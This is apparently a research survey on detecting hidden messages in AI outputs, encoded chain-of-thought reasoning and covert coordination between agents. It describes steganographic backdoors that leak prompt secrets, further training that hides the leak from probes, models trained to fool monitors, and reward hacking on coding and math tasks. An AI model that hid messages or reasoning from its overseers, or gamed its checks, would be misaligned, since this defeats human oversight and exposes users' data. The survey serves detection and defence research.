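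## What have experiments on steganographic text shown?

It is easiest to test whether synergy can reveal a hidden message when researchers plant the message themselves, because they then know both the secret and the code. The closest anyone has come to this test is *Now You (Still) See Me*, in which Westphal and colleagues trained models to leak secrets through their choice of words. They proved that a leak hidden well enough from probes must take the form of synergy, and used this result to make the leak detectable again. However, they detected it with ordinary probes and never estimated the synergy itself.

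### Why output statistics fail

The June 2026 paper builds on *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, January 2026), which describes an institution that runs an open model on its own computers so that no data can leave. Before the institution downloaded the model, an attacker fine-tuned it (trained it further on extra examples). When a prompt contains a password, the model writes a fluent answer that encodes the password, and the attacker reads it from whatever the institution publishes.

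The code divides the model's vocabulary into two halves, one for 0 and one for 1, and the model picks each token from the half that matches the next bit. An earlier attack, TrojanStego, divided the vocabulary by whether each token's number was odd or even, a rule that a simple classifier could learn perfectly. The January experiments divided it with a random plane through the space of token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. This code was harder for classifiers to decode without access to the plane.

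The key is the plane, which stays the same for every message. A fixed key produces no synergy with the text, as with the S and L convention in the market. Any synergy in these experiments must therefore be inside the model.

The usual way to detect steganography is to compare suspicious text with ordinary text, for example by KL divergence. A perfectly secure sender defeats this test by leaving the distribution of text unchanged. The fine-tuned models change the distribution, but innocent fine-tuning also changes it, and the defender doesn't know how an innocent version of the model would write. In the experiments, KL divergence and perplexity both rose. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Westphal and colleagues consider both increases typical of heavy fine-tuning.

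They also calculated how small the change to the model's token probabilities could be. If the most likely next token has a probability of 0.5 and the token that the code requires has a probability of 0.3, making the required token the most likely one requires a KL divergence of at least 0.026 nats. They applied this figure to a code that hides ten bits in every token, but such a code needs 1,024 groups of tokens instead of two. The most likely token in a randomly chosen group has an average probability below 0.001. Raising a token with a probability of 0.001 above one with 0.5 requires at least 0.6 nats, over 20 times as much. The argument that the change can be small is more convincing for one bit per token, the rate used in the experiments.

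### Probes that recover the secret

The January paper therefore examined the activations instead of the text. The researchers gave each fine-tuned model 1,000 prompts with different secrets and trained linear probes to recover the secrets from the activations. They did the same with the original model. Both models read the secret in the prompt, so the activations of both should contain some trace of it, but the trace should be stronger in a model that is about to encode the secret in its output.

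In most of the fine-tuned models, probes built with knowledge of the code predicted the individual bits with 95% to 100% accuracy at the final layer, compared with about 60% in the original models. Probes built without that knowledge, which predicted an embedding of the whole secret, also did better on the fine-tuned models. Both results largely held when a quarter of the training examples were ordinary instructions.

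One control looks like the earlier XOR examples but contains no independent key. The researchers XORed the secret's 32 bits with a mask so that nobody could decode the secret from the text. They computed the mask from the secret itself, so the transmitted bits still depended only on the secret. The message was hard to read because the code was complicated, not because the reader lacked a random key. The embedding probes still found a stronger trace than in the original models, except when the researchers had retrained all of Ministral 8B's weights. The bit probes succeeded in only three of eight cases.

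In June, Westphal and colleagues repeated the test on five open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Each secret was a string of four printable characters, written as 32 bits. To recover the secrets, they used two probes, a ridge probe, which is a linear probe with a penalty on large weights, and a small neural network. They counted a model as detected only if, at every layer they examined, a probe recovered the secret better from it than from the original model. Each probe detected four of the five models. The ridge probe missed Qwen3 14B and the neural network missed Llama 3.1 8B, so together they detected all five.

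The researchers set the threshold for each layer to give a 5% false alarm rate on the original models. In practice, a defender would have to distinguish leaking models from models fine-tuned for harmless purposes, which might also carry more information about their prompts than the originals do. The 5% figure doesn't measure how often the probes would wrongly flag these harmless models.

Further training then hid the secrets from both probes in all five models, although the intended reader could still recover 58% to 79% of them exactly. Widening the neural probe made little difference, except that very wide probes detected the secrets in Phi-4 14B.

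### Why successful hiding requires synergy

Westphal and colleagues explain this result with a theorem about an idealised model. It uses five variables:

- S is the secret.
- C is the visible content of the response.
- A is the part of the activations that reflects this content.
- W is the part of the activations that depends only on how the user happened to word the prompt, such as "Can you fix this?" or "Please fix this".
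- Y is the response.

The theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The secret is independent of the wording, so I(S;W) = 0.
- A determines the content, so H(C|A) = 0.
- A and W together determine the response.
- Someone who reads the response has at most δ bits of uncertainty left about the secret, so H(S|Y) ≤ δ.
- For any given content, A has the same distribution whatever the secret is, and this distribution matches the original model's.

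The last assumption defines successful hiding as zero KL divergence between the distribution of A in the leaking model, given a secret and content, and its distribution in the original model, given the same content. Averaged over secrets and contents, this divergence is the sum of I(S;A|C) and a second divergence that compares the two models without regard to the secret. Neither term can be negative, so I(S;A|C) and the second divergence are both zero.

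The proof starts from the interaction information between A and W about the secret:

I(S;A,W) − I(S;A) − I(S;W)

1. The last term is zero because the secret is independent of the wording. By the chain rule, the other two leave I(S;W|A), which is what the wording adds for someone who already knows A.
2. A determines the content, so someone who knows A learns nothing more from C. Therefore I(S;W|A) = I(S;W|A,C).
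3. For a given content, the chain rule gives I(S;A,W|C) = I(S;A|C) + I(S;W|A,C). Successful hiding makes the first term on the right zero, so I(S;W|A,C) = I(S;A,W|C).
4. By definition, I(S;A,W|C) = H(S|C) − H(S|A,W,C). Since A and W determine the response, someone who knows both is no more uncertain about the secret than someone who has read the response. Therefore H(S|A,W,C) ≤ δ.

Together, these steps give

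I(S;A,W) − I(S;A) − I(S;W) ≥ H(S|C) − δ

The secret must therefore be in the combination of A and W. This applies the general secrecy argument inside the model, with A as the message and the remaining freedom of wording as the key.

The key W is independent of the secret, so W alone carries no information about it. This interaction information therefore equals the synergy under every definition that splits information into non-negative parts, and most of the dispute over definitions does not affect the theorem.

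The secret is four random characters, each drawn from 95 printable ones, so it carries 4 log₂(95) = 26.3 bits. In Phi-4 14B, the least accurate of the five models, the reader gets 98.2% of the transmitted bits right, which leaves at most about 4.2 bits of uncertainty about the secret. If the content reveals nothing about the secret and the other assumptions hold, at least 22 bits must be synergy.

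The proof also holds when the hiding is slightly imperfect. If the average divergence is ε bits instead of zero, then I(S;A|C) is at most ε, and the lower bound on the synergy falls by only ε, to H(S|C) − δ − ε.

### Restricting the freedom of wording

A second theorem shows what happens when the wording has too little freedom to serve as a key. W can't supply more information than it contains, so I(S;W|A,C) is at most H(W|A,C). Without assuming successful hiding, the chain rule in step 3 and the limit in step 4 then give

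I(S;A|C) ≥ H(S|C) − δ − H(W|A,C)

If the right-hand side is positive, A must carry information about the secret, so the hiding has failed. This is the earlier rule that a key needs at least as much entropy as the secret. For example, if the prompts given to Phi-4 left only 10 bits of freedom in the wording, at least 12 bits of the secret would leak into A.

Westphal and colleagues tested this prediction with prompts that followed one template, "Can you help me [DO] my [THING]?", and differed only in topic. They mixed these with varied prompts in batches of 2,000, raising the number of template prompts from 250 to 2,000 in steps of 250 and training new probes at each step. As the share of template prompts rose, the probes recovered more of the secret, and both types of probe could again distinguish all five models from the originals.

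The models still leaked their secrets under these conditions, with exact recovery rates between 52% and 77%. The template's disruption of the code was therefore not the only reason the probes had succeeded.

| Model | Probes that flagged it at first | Exact recovery at first | After further training | On template prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Both | 40.0% | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ridge only | 52.5% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
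| Ministral 8B | Both | 61.5% | 79.2% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | Neural only | 51.5% | 68.3% | 66.1% |
| Phi-4 14B | Both | 37.5% | 58.2% | 52.3% |

The theorem predicts this result, but there is also a simpler explanation. A probe has to distinguish the secret from everything else that varies between prompts, and a template removes much of that variation. When the researchers kept the prompt fixed and changed only the secret, even the original models revealed a lot about it. This is why they compared each leaking model with its original. The comparison shows that the leaking models carry a stronger trace of the secret, but it doesn't show whether the wording acted as a key or only added noise.

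Training a probe on one template and testing it on another could show whether the wording acts as a key or only adds noise. Changing the template should scramble the probe's output if the wording is a key, but the probe should still work reasonably well if the wording is only noise.

The split of the activations into A and W is also idealised. No procedure exists for finding the two parts in a real model, and nobody measured how much freedom the template left. In the proof, all this freedom comes from the prompt. A real model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so its response can vary even when the prompt doesn't. The researchers also assume that the secret barely affects A in the original model. They acknowledge this is not strictly true, because the activations of a transformer (the standard design for language models) preserve everything in the prompt.

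The theorem also doesn't limit a detector that receives all of the activations. It assumes that A and W together reveal nearly the whole secret, and Westphal and colleagues note that a strong enough detector could in principle recover the secret from them. A defender who knew the plane could decode the response as the attacker does. The probes in the experiments also received a compressed version of all the activations at each layer, rather than A alone, so their failure must come partly from their own limits or from the compression. A linear probe can't undo an XOR, and the neural probe had at most 2,000 examples to learn how the wording and the secret interact.

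A defender can train the probes on known secrets by putting invented passwords into prompts, as the researchers did, but this works only if the model leaks passwords. A model that leaked only medical records, for instance, might go undetected.

The most direct test of the theory would be to measure the synergy and check whether it falls when prompts follow a template. One of the researchers had already worked on measuring synergy in other data. *Partial Information Decomposition for Data Interpretability and Feature Selection* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) scores each input by its information about the target, its contribution to synergy and its redundancy with other inputs.

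A small version of this test looks feasible. Researchers could randomly choose one of two templates for each prompt, then treat the template choice and a compressed activation as the two sources and one bit of the secret as the target. If the model uses the template as a key, the sources should show synergy. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the model might use a different feature of the wording or the compression might discard the code.

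### Scoring the sender, the reader and the monitor separately

Exact recovery depends on both the sender's ability to encode the secret and the reader's ability to decode it. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, scored these abilities separately. They told three commercial models to hide a short phrase in the answer to an ordinary request, using one of six codes, and collected 7,200 answers. Another instance of the same model, given the code but not the phrase, tried to decode each answer. A program given the phrase checked whether the phrase could be reconstructed from the text. In a supplementary analysis, a monitor that saw only the request and the answer rated how suspicious the answer looked.

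The readers recovered the phrase from 4,821 answers. They missed it in another 168 answers, although the program could reconstruct it from those. In 946 of the 4,821 answers, the phrase did not appear openly and the program could not reconstruct it. In those cases, the readers may have used patterns that the program didn't cover, or they may have guessed.

The senders often chose their own way to apply a code. One code required the model to convert each letter into eight binary digits but did not specify how to put the digits into the text. One of Gemini 3.5 Flash's answers began "That old union was soon made the first". These words have 4, 3, 5, 3, 4, 4, 3 and 5 letters. Writing 0 for each even length and 1 for each odd length gives 01110011, the standard binary code for the letter "s".

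The program initially searched only for literal binary digits and found none in Gemini's 400 answers with this code, although Gemini itself recovered the phrase from 331 of them. After inspecting the answers, the researchers added six checks for patterns in word lengths and initial letters. These found the phrase in 706 more answers across all the codes, 675 of them by Gemini. The checks found no matches in 1,500 answers paired with the wrong phrase.

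Even someone who chose the code might give a synergy estimator the wrong features. Measuring which digits appear in the text would have missed a message in the word lengths under any definition of synergy.

Whether a hidden message can be read also depends on the model reading it. Tailor and colleagues gave three models the same 158 answers, which hid phrases in their word lengths, and the same description of the code. Gemini recovered 157 phrases, GPT-5.4 mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 one. On a set of 72 answers with various patterns, detailed instructions for extracting the hidden symbols raised Claude's score from 5 to 57 and GPT's from 16 to 30. A model's failure to find a message is therefore weak evidence that the text contains none.

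Even when a model returns the correct hidden phrase, it may not have read every letter. The researchers changed one character of the hidden phrase in 58 answers, for example from "media molds us" to "meeia molds us". Gemini returned the original phrase in 44 cases and the edited one in only four, apparently because it filled in a plausible phrase. The phrases came from a list of 412, so each carried at most 8.7 bits, even though some were 20 characters long. Counting every correct letter as transmitted information would greatly overstate the channel's capacity.

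The monitor's ratings are a baseline that a synergy detector would have to beat. The monitor did not know the code and used no information theory. When Gemini hid messages in word lengths, the monitor rated the answer as more suspicious than an innocent one in 98% of comparisons, with ties counted as half. When Gemini instead used initial letters, with A to M for one binary digit and N to Z for the other, the figure was 72%. The two sets of answers responded to different requests, so the hiding method may not explain the whole gap.

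### No synergy estimates on hidden messages yet

No published study appears to run a PID estimator on steganographic text. Riedl and Rosas describe applications to attention heads, groups of agents and image generators. The nearest work on text is *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, which measured synergy between the premises of arguments in ordinary student essays.

Its method uses a language model to calculate how probable a claim is given both premises, only one of them, or neither. The differences between the logarithms of these probabilities give the three mutual informations, and MMI gives the redundancy. This avoids counting word combinations. The method could be adapted to hidden messages by replacing the claim with the secret and the premises with the text and the key.

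The essays also show why a baseline would be necessary. When the researchers paired claims with unrelated premises, they still measured 0.12 bits of redundancy per token, about a fifth of the amount for the real pairs. MMI could also raise a false alarm if the key is not independent of the secret.

A larger difficulty is that the language model must be able to use the key. If it can't, giving it both the text and the key won't raise the probability it assigns to the right secret, and the estimate will be close to zero even if the text contains the whole message. With the word-length code, Gemini could produce a high estimate and Claude Haiku 4.5 one near zero from the same texts. The method would therefore measure usable information, which *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* uses as the basis for its own test, rather than the total information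 that PID assumes.

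## Can these measures reveal reasoning encoded in a chain of thought?

In encoded reasoning, the same model is both the sender and the intended reader. It writes a chain of thought and then uses it to produce an answer, so a detector can use the answer as its target instead of a planted secret. However, ordinary reasoning also carries information about the answer, and in many problems the question alone determines the answer.

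### Question, reasoning, answer and monitor

Let Q be the question, Z the chain of thought, A the model's answer and M the monitor's reading of Z, such as a plain-language account of the reasoning. Encoded reasoning means that Z carries information about A that Q and M lack:

I(A;Z|Q,M) > 0

If the monitor has only Q and Z to work from, the chain rule gives

I(A;Z|Q) = I(A;M|Q) + I(A;Z|Q,M)

The left side is all the information the chain of thought adds to the question. The first term on the right is the part the monitor captured, and the last term is the part it missed. A monitor can miss information even when the chain contains no encoded reasoning. One that reduces the whole chain to "safe" or "unsafe" loses harmless details, and a weak one may fail to follow difficult mathematics.

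Searching for synergy between Q and Z leaves out M, which makes honest and encoded reasoning hard to tell apart. Suppose the answer is equally likely to be "apple" or "pear". The table gives the decomposition in bits for several chains of thought, including decorative ones, which look useful but don't influence the answer.

| Chain of thought | Red | Un_Q | Un_Z | Syn | Missed by monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
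| Honest: states what follows from the question | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest: makes a free choice and states it | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest: picks "the second fruit" from a randomly ordered list in the question | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Decorative: padding, while the question settles the answer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decorative: justifies a free choice already made | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Encoded: a fixed code for a free choice | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
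| Encoded: a free choice XORed with a random detail of the question | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

"The second fruit" has as much synergy as the encrypted choice, and the fixed code has none. Only the last column identifies the encoded cases, but it doesn't separate honest from decorative reasoning, because mutual information doesn't show whether the text caused the answer.

Testing whether a reasoning step affects the model's answer requires an experiment. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) slightly changed the numbers in one step at a time and measured how much the model's confidence in its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too, then averaged the two effects. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the average was at most half a percentage point for nearly 60% of the steps written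 by Qwen3.6-35B and about 35% of those by Kimi-K2.6.

Changing the numbers would not remove a code based on word choice, so these steps could still contain encoded reasoning. But another model kept most of its accuracy when the lowest-scoring half of its reasoning steps was deleted, which suggests that those steps contributed little that the model needed, encoded or not.

Some hidden computation leaves nothing in the text to decode. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) notes that models can benefit from writing meaningless filler tokens, because each extra token allows more internal computation. If the filler is always the same, Z carries no information and none of the measures in the table can detect the computation.

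### When the question determines the answer

Take the equation 32u + 4 = 3044. A small model may need to write out the steps to find that u is 95, but the equation allows no other value. Shannon's measures ignore the work needed to find it. Given the question, no uncertainty about the correct answer remains, so H(A|Q) = 0 and

I(A;Z|Q) = Un_Z + Syn = 0

When the parts are non-negative, the chain's unique information and the synergy are both zero. I(A;Z|Q,M) is also zero, so even the four-variable test fails.

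The model could write "95" in plain English or in a private code, and in both cases the decomposition would show only redundancy with the question. If it encrypted 95 with a key taken from the question's wording, the chain alone would reveal nothing and all the information would be unique to the question, exactly as with padding. Any PID detector that uses the question and the chain as its sources will therefore report zero synergy on arithmetic, however much the model relies on a hidden calculation. (If a definition allows negative parts, it can report synergy here, but only with an equal negative amount of unique information.)

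A partial remedy is to use the model's own answer as the target instead of the correct one. If some chains lead the model to 95 and others to 94, its answer is uncertain and the chain can carry information about it. But if the hidden reasoning is completely reliable, so that every chain leads to 95, the information is zero again and the measure fails.

*Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) also starts from the conditional mutual information between reasoning and answer, but estimates it from a language model's uncertainty about the answer before and after each step. If the model initially finds eight answers equally likely and only one remains plausible after it reads the chain, the chain scores 3 bits. This is true even in arithmetic, where the question already determines the answer, because the score measures usable information, which depends on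 what a particular reader can work out. If the reader is the model that wrote the chain, encoded reasoning scores as high as plain reasoning.

Experiments like those of Zhao and colleagues avoid the problem differently, by testing the model on altered steps it would not have written itself. They can therefore show that the model relies on a step even if its normal answer never varies.

### Conditions for monitorability

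The most detailed application of mutual information to this problem is by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. They consider a monitor that predicts some property Y of the model's output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. They compare the best possible monitor that reads the question and the chain with the best possible one that reads only the question. The gain in accuracy, δ, satisfies

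0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y;Z|Q))

with the information in nats. If the chain carries 0.01 nats about cheating, reading it can raise accuracy by at most 14 percentage points. High accuracy requires much more information. For a yes/no property that the question leaves completely open, 70% accuracy takes at least 0.12 bits, 90% takes 0.53 and 99% takes 0.92.

Since the property depends only on the question and the output A, the chain rule also gives

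I(A;Z|Q) = I(Y;Z|Q) + I(A;Z|Q,Y)

A chain must carry information about the output to help the monitor, but that isn't sufficient. It might determine the variable names in a program and reveal nothing about whether the program cheats. Anwar and colleagues also claim that I(A;Z|Q) is positive whenever the model needs the chain to solve the task. The equation is a counterexample, because a model that needs to write out the steps but always reaches 95 has I(A;Z|Q) = 0.

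Real monitors also lose accuracy when they fail to predict the output from the chain of thought (the "information gap") or fail to detect the property even when they have the output ("elicitation error"). Encoded reasoning widens the information gap, but using the monitored model to predict the output closes it, because the model's own predictions are correct by definition.

### Estimating and rewarding the information

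To estimate I(A;Z|Q), the researchers sample 16 chains for each question, with one output per chain. They compare an output's probability after its own chain with its average probability after all 16:

Estimate = log p(A|Z,Q) − log(average of p(A|Z′,Q) over the 16 chains Z′)

An output that is equally likely after every chain scores zero. One that is possible only after its own chain gets the maximum score, log 16 (4 bits or 2.77 nats). The average includes the output's own chain, which makes the baseline too high, so the expected estimate is a lower bound on the true information. The researchers divide the score by the length of the output so that models can't raise it by writing more.

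They used this estimate as a reward in three tasks where the model can cheat. In a programming task, the model can write code that passes the two tests it sees but fails a third. In a mathematics task, the grader accepts any negative number. In the last task, the model translates mathematical statements into the formal language Lean, and the translation is accepted if it compiles, even if it changes the meaning. A monitor reads the question and the chain of thought, and some versions of the training reward the model when the monitor finds no cheating.

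The table shows the final results for Qwen models with 7 billion parameters.

| Task | Reward | Estimate (nats) | Monitor accuracy | Cheating | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Task only | 0.002 | 92% | 96% | 3% |
| Programming | Task and monitor | 0.004 | 28% | 72% | 25% |
| Programming | Task, monitor and estimate | 0.030 | 89% | 12% | 71% |
| Mathematics | Task only | −0.116 | 32% | 99% | 1% |
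| Mathematics | Task and monitor | −0.160 | 6% | 97% | 1% |
| Mathematics | Task, monitor and estimate | 0.069 | 94% | 1% | 19% |
| Lean | Task only | 0.019 | 16% | 85% | 14% |
| Lean | Task and monitor | 0.023 | 1% | 98% | 1% |
| Lean | Task, monitor and estimate | 0.059 | 51% | 26% | 23% |

Rewarding the estimate greatly reduced cheating and made the monitor more accurate in all three tasks. A model could raise the estimate by copying its output into the chain, and in Lean, 53% of chains contained the complete output. But removing the copied passages changed the monitor's accuracy by less than two percentage points in every task.

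The estimate works much less well as a detector. In programming, the model trained only on the task had the lowest estimate, yet the monitor was right 92% of the time because the model usually cheated openly. In Lean, the model that fooled the monitor almost every time had an estimate of 0.023. This was slightly higher than the 0.019 for a model trained on a reward that cheating couldn't earn, although the monitor was 79% accurate on this second model.

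The negative values also suggest that the figures are better treated as a training signal than as literal amounts of information. If the outputs are sampled from the same probabilities that the formula uses, the average before dividing by length is an average KL divergence, which can't be negative. Dividing by length or sampling from slightly different probabilities could make it negative.

In most of these experiments, the models left the reasoning behind their outputs out of the chain of thought rather than encoding it there. They described a general program and then wrote code for the visible tests, or worked through the mathematics and then changed the sign of the answer. An estimate of how closely the chain matches the output is well suited to discouraging this behavior.

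### Training a model to be unreadable

A further experiment by Anwar and colleagues did give the model an incentive to encode its reasoning. The model solves simple equations like the one above while a monitor reads its chain of thought and predicts whether the answer will be right. The model earns rewards for correct answers and for making the monitor predict that the answer will be wrong, so the ideal strategy is to reason correctly in a form that only the model can follow.

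When rewarded only for the task, a 3-billion-parameter model solved almost all the equations in readable chains of about 150 tokens. When it was also rewarded for misleading the monitor, the monitor rejected almost every chain, but accuracy fell to about 60%. The model had left out steps rather than invented a code, which shortened the chains to about 100 tokens, and it sometimes failed to do those steps correctly internally.

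The researchers then added the information estimate to the reward and trained the model five times:

- One run stopped misleading the monitor. It solved almost every equation in readable chains of about 400 tokens.
- Three runs partly succeeded at both goals. They showed more of the arithmetic but sometimes included mistakes that the model ignored in its final answer.
- One run produced extremely unreadable reasoning and misled the monitor, but failed at the equations. Its monitor had instructions to accept incomplete reasoning, so leaving out steps no longer worked reliably.

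The unreadable run had by far the highest information estimate, as expected, because the formula uses the model's own probabilities and the model can decode its own code. The estimate approximates I(A;Z|Q), which includes both information the monitor can extract and information it misses, so either a clear explanation or a private code can produce a high value. The run also failed the task, so it doesn't show that the model could reason usefully in code. Schulz and colleagues likewise found that disguised reasoning was harder to learn than either hidden messages or reasoning in an obvious code.

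For a model with 7 billion parameters, the effect of adding the estimate to the reward depended on the monitor's instructions. The monitor still wrongly rejected 80% of chains under the original instructions, but adding the estimate almost fully restored its accuracy when the instructions included a warning about missing steps.

Anwar and colleagues suggest calculating the estimate with the monitor's probabilities instead, which would penalise codes that the monitor can't read. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* describes an existing proposal for such a training objective. To detect these codes, an overseer could calculate both versions of the estimate and look for chains that help the model predict its answer much more than they help the monitor predict it. The monitorability study didn't try this.

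### Splitting information between reasoning steps

Researchers have also applied PID itself to chains of thought, but to measure their quality. Halder, Zhang and Dutta introduced SLIDER in *Interpreting Chain-of-thought Reasoning via Partial Information Decomposition*. This method takes two consecutive steps as the sources and the final answer as the target. Their fuller paper from October 2026, *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, also compares each step with all the steps before it. Both papers aim to find wrong and repetitive reasoning.

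A single chain is only one sample, so the October paper uses another language model to write up to 50 versions of each problem and its solution, changing only the numbers. A small text encoder turns the earlier steps, the current step and the answer into lists of numbers, and a clustering algorithm sorts each of the three into ten categories. The method then counts how often the categories occur together and calculates the parts using BROJA.

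Changing the numbers makes the answer vary between versions, so the steps can carry information about it. The question is never used as a source, because it would determine the answer in every version and the steps could add no information.

The simplest test used 500 problems with the steps 3x, 2y and 3x + 2y. The first two steps had high synergy about the answer, even though nothing was hidden. When the researchers corrupted one of these steps increasingly often, the synergy and that step's unique information fell, while the other step's unique information rose. They also proved that adding independent noise to a step can't increase its unique information. Tests on 1,000 versions of a word problem about exercise found similar changes in unique information. All these tests measured the effects of known errors, which is easier than finding unknown errors in a new chain.

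The method marks a reasoning step as repetitive if its redundancy with earlier steps exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the step's unique information or its synergy with earlier steps, whichever is larger, multiplied by an adjustable weight. On PRMBench, a dataset with labelled reasoning errors, the method identified redundant steps with 62% accuracy, compared with 52% for a measure of text similarity and 48% for one based on information gain.

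The number of repetitive steps also rose with the length of the chain, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.95 across three models on GSM8K. Some of this correlation is expected, because a longer chain usually has more steps that could count as repetitive.

The estimates are uncertain. Three variables with ten categories each have 1,000 possible combinations, far too many for 50 versions to cover, so the estimates may have sampling bias. In one example with 1,000 versions, synergy nearly tripled when the researchers used 20 categories instead of ten, although the largest part stayed the same.

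Several parts of the method would have to change before it could detect concealment:

- **The samples:** The monitored model would have to solve each new version itself. SLIDER has another model rewrite the original solution, which could copy a code without updating the hidden values or remove it altogether.
- **The categories:** They would have to preserve small differences in wording, which clusters based on meaning can erase.
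- **The sources:** The monitor's reading would have to be one of them, so that the calculation could separate what the monitor missed from what it understood.
- **The target:** It would have to remain uncertain once the question is known, or the calculation would have to leave the question out. Without the question, I(A;Z|M) can detect an encoded "95", but it also counts any clue that the chain copied from the question and the monitor left out.

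The hidden sums that Schulz and colleagues planted in packing problems would make a good test. The baseline would be a chain of thought that contains no hidden sum, written for the same problem.

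## Can they reveal covert signals between agents?

An overseer can record both the message one agent sends another and what the receiver does next. The receiver's action can then serve as the target, just as the answer did for a chain of thought. But agents that share a task also depend on each other for innocent reasons. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), the fullest application of PID to groups of language models, found significant synergy in groups whose members couldn't send each other anything.

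### Synergy over time

Time-delayed mutual information measures how much a system's present state reveals about a later state. If X_t is an agent's move in round t, then I(X_t;X_{t+1}) is how much that move reveals about the agent's next one. Riedl built two main tests from this quantity.

The pairwise test, mentioned earlier in connection with System 2, takes the current moves of two agents as the sources and their joint next move as the target. The group's score is the median synergy over all pairs (45 pairs for ten agents).

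The whole-minus-parts score needs a single number V that summarises the group, such as the sum of everyone's moves:

Score = I(V_t;V_t+1) − Σ I(Xk,t;V_t+1)

A positive score means the summary predicts its own future better than the agents' separate contributions do when added together. Calculating the score doesn't require a definition of redundancy, and the score can respond to synergy among any number of agents. However, redundancy can outweigh synergy in this score, as it can in the redundancy-synergy index.

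### Ten agents guess a number

In Riedl's game, each of ten GPT-4.1 agents picks a number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, every agent gets the same feedback, "too high" or "too low". The agents don't know what the others guessed or how many others there are. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so a group does better when its members adjust by different amounts.

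Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. Agents in the plain condition had only the rules and advice to search by halving the range. Those in the persona condition also had an invented identity, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. In the third condition, agents had a persona and were told to consider what the others might guess and to complement them.

Riedl subtracted an equal share of the target from each guess and sorted the results into low and high. Riedl measured redundancy mainly with I_min and used MMI as a check, although Riedl and Rosas name MMI in their later summary. Riedl calls MMI the more conservative choice for synergy, but it gives the highest synergy value of any non-negative definition.

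Both measures can report synergy for agents that merely repeat their own moves, so a lot depends on the baseline. Riedl used several:

- **Swapped identities:** Exchange the guesses among the agents within each round, which breaks up any stable roles.
- **Reordered rounds:** Cut the game into blocks of two rounds and shuffle the blocks, moving all agents together. This disrupts patterns over time, including each agent's tendency to follow on from its own last guess. Even independent agents might therefore exceed this baseline.
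- **Simulated agents:** Calculate what agents would do if each ran its own search from the shared feedback, and look only at how the real agents differ from that.

On the pairwise test, about 32% of groups had significant synergy at the 5% level, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance. The share was 37% in the plain condition, 44% with personas and 18% with the added instruction. With MMI and a different bias correction, the overall share was 20%.

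Only 3.5% of groups had a significant whole-minus-parts score, which is less than chance would produce. The combined evidence from all 600 groups was still very strong (p < 10⁻¹⁶), so many groups probably had a slight tendency that was too weak to detect individually. Researchers can use such a tendency to compare prompts, but an overseer can't use it to judge a single group.

The results also depended on the baseline. When Riedl used three categories instead of two and removed each agent's trend over time, the plain and persona groups showed pairwise synergy, but the groups with the added instruction did not (p = 0.99). When Riedl instead compared the same data with the simulated agents, only the groups with the added instruction passed the test (p = 0.025).

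There was little sign of coordination among more than two agents. In the persona condition and the condition with the added instruction, three agents together predicted the group's next error no better than the best pair among them. Three other large models also showed synergy, while the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to coordinate.

The synergy also seems to have been useful. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with both did better. A detector that flags high synergy could therefore also flag good teamwork.

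### How shared feedback imitates a signal

A smaller version of the game shows where such synergy can come from. Two agents each guess low or high by tossing a fair coin. The feedback is "too high" only if both guess high. In the next round, both agents go lower after "too high" and higher otherwise.

Each agent's next move now depends on both current guesses, because the feedback does, even if neither agent knows that the other exists. This is the earlier example of a target that is 1 only when two independent fair bits are both 1, so every non-negative definition gives between 0.189 and 0.5 bits of synergy.

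An overseer can remove this false alarm by conditioning on the feedback, F. Once F is known, the next moves are certain, so the current guesses add no information about them. Conditioning on a shared cause also removes false alarms from ordinary dependence. For example, two sellers who both raise their prices when a public cost index rises look coordinated until the overseer accounts for the index.

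But the feedback is also an effect of the current guesses, and conditioning on an effect creates dependence between its causes. Suppose the overseer compares the two current guesses. They come from separate coin tosses, so they share no information. If the feedback was not "too high", however, three combinations remain: low and low, low and high, or high and low. Anyone who then learns that one agent guessed high also knows that the other guessed low.

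| Information between | Without the feedback | Given the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Both current guesses and the next move | 0.811 bits | 0 |
| One current guess and the other | 0 | 0.189 bits |

The overseer should therefore condition on what the agents read before they acted, not on what their actions caused. An overseer can easily condition on an effect when selecting data. For example, examining only the auctions that ended in a sale conditions on an effect of the bids.

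Conditioning on inputs won't stop two agents from looking coordinated if they both read a news page that nobody logged. The overseer also has to leave the suspected message out of the conditioning. Given everything the receiver read, including that message, the sender's secret doesn't help predict the receiver's action, so a real signal would disappear along with the false ones.

### Tests based on behaviour

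*Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games* (Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava, 2022) describes an early test for collusion between game-playing agents, which uses the mutual information between players' actions as a sign of collusion. The paper reports that the test detected varying levels of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors and also worked in poker. Rock-paper-scissors is a favourable case because players move at the same time, and the actions of independent random players share no information. In forms of poker with face-up cards, honest players all react to the same cards, so the overseer has to account for those cards.

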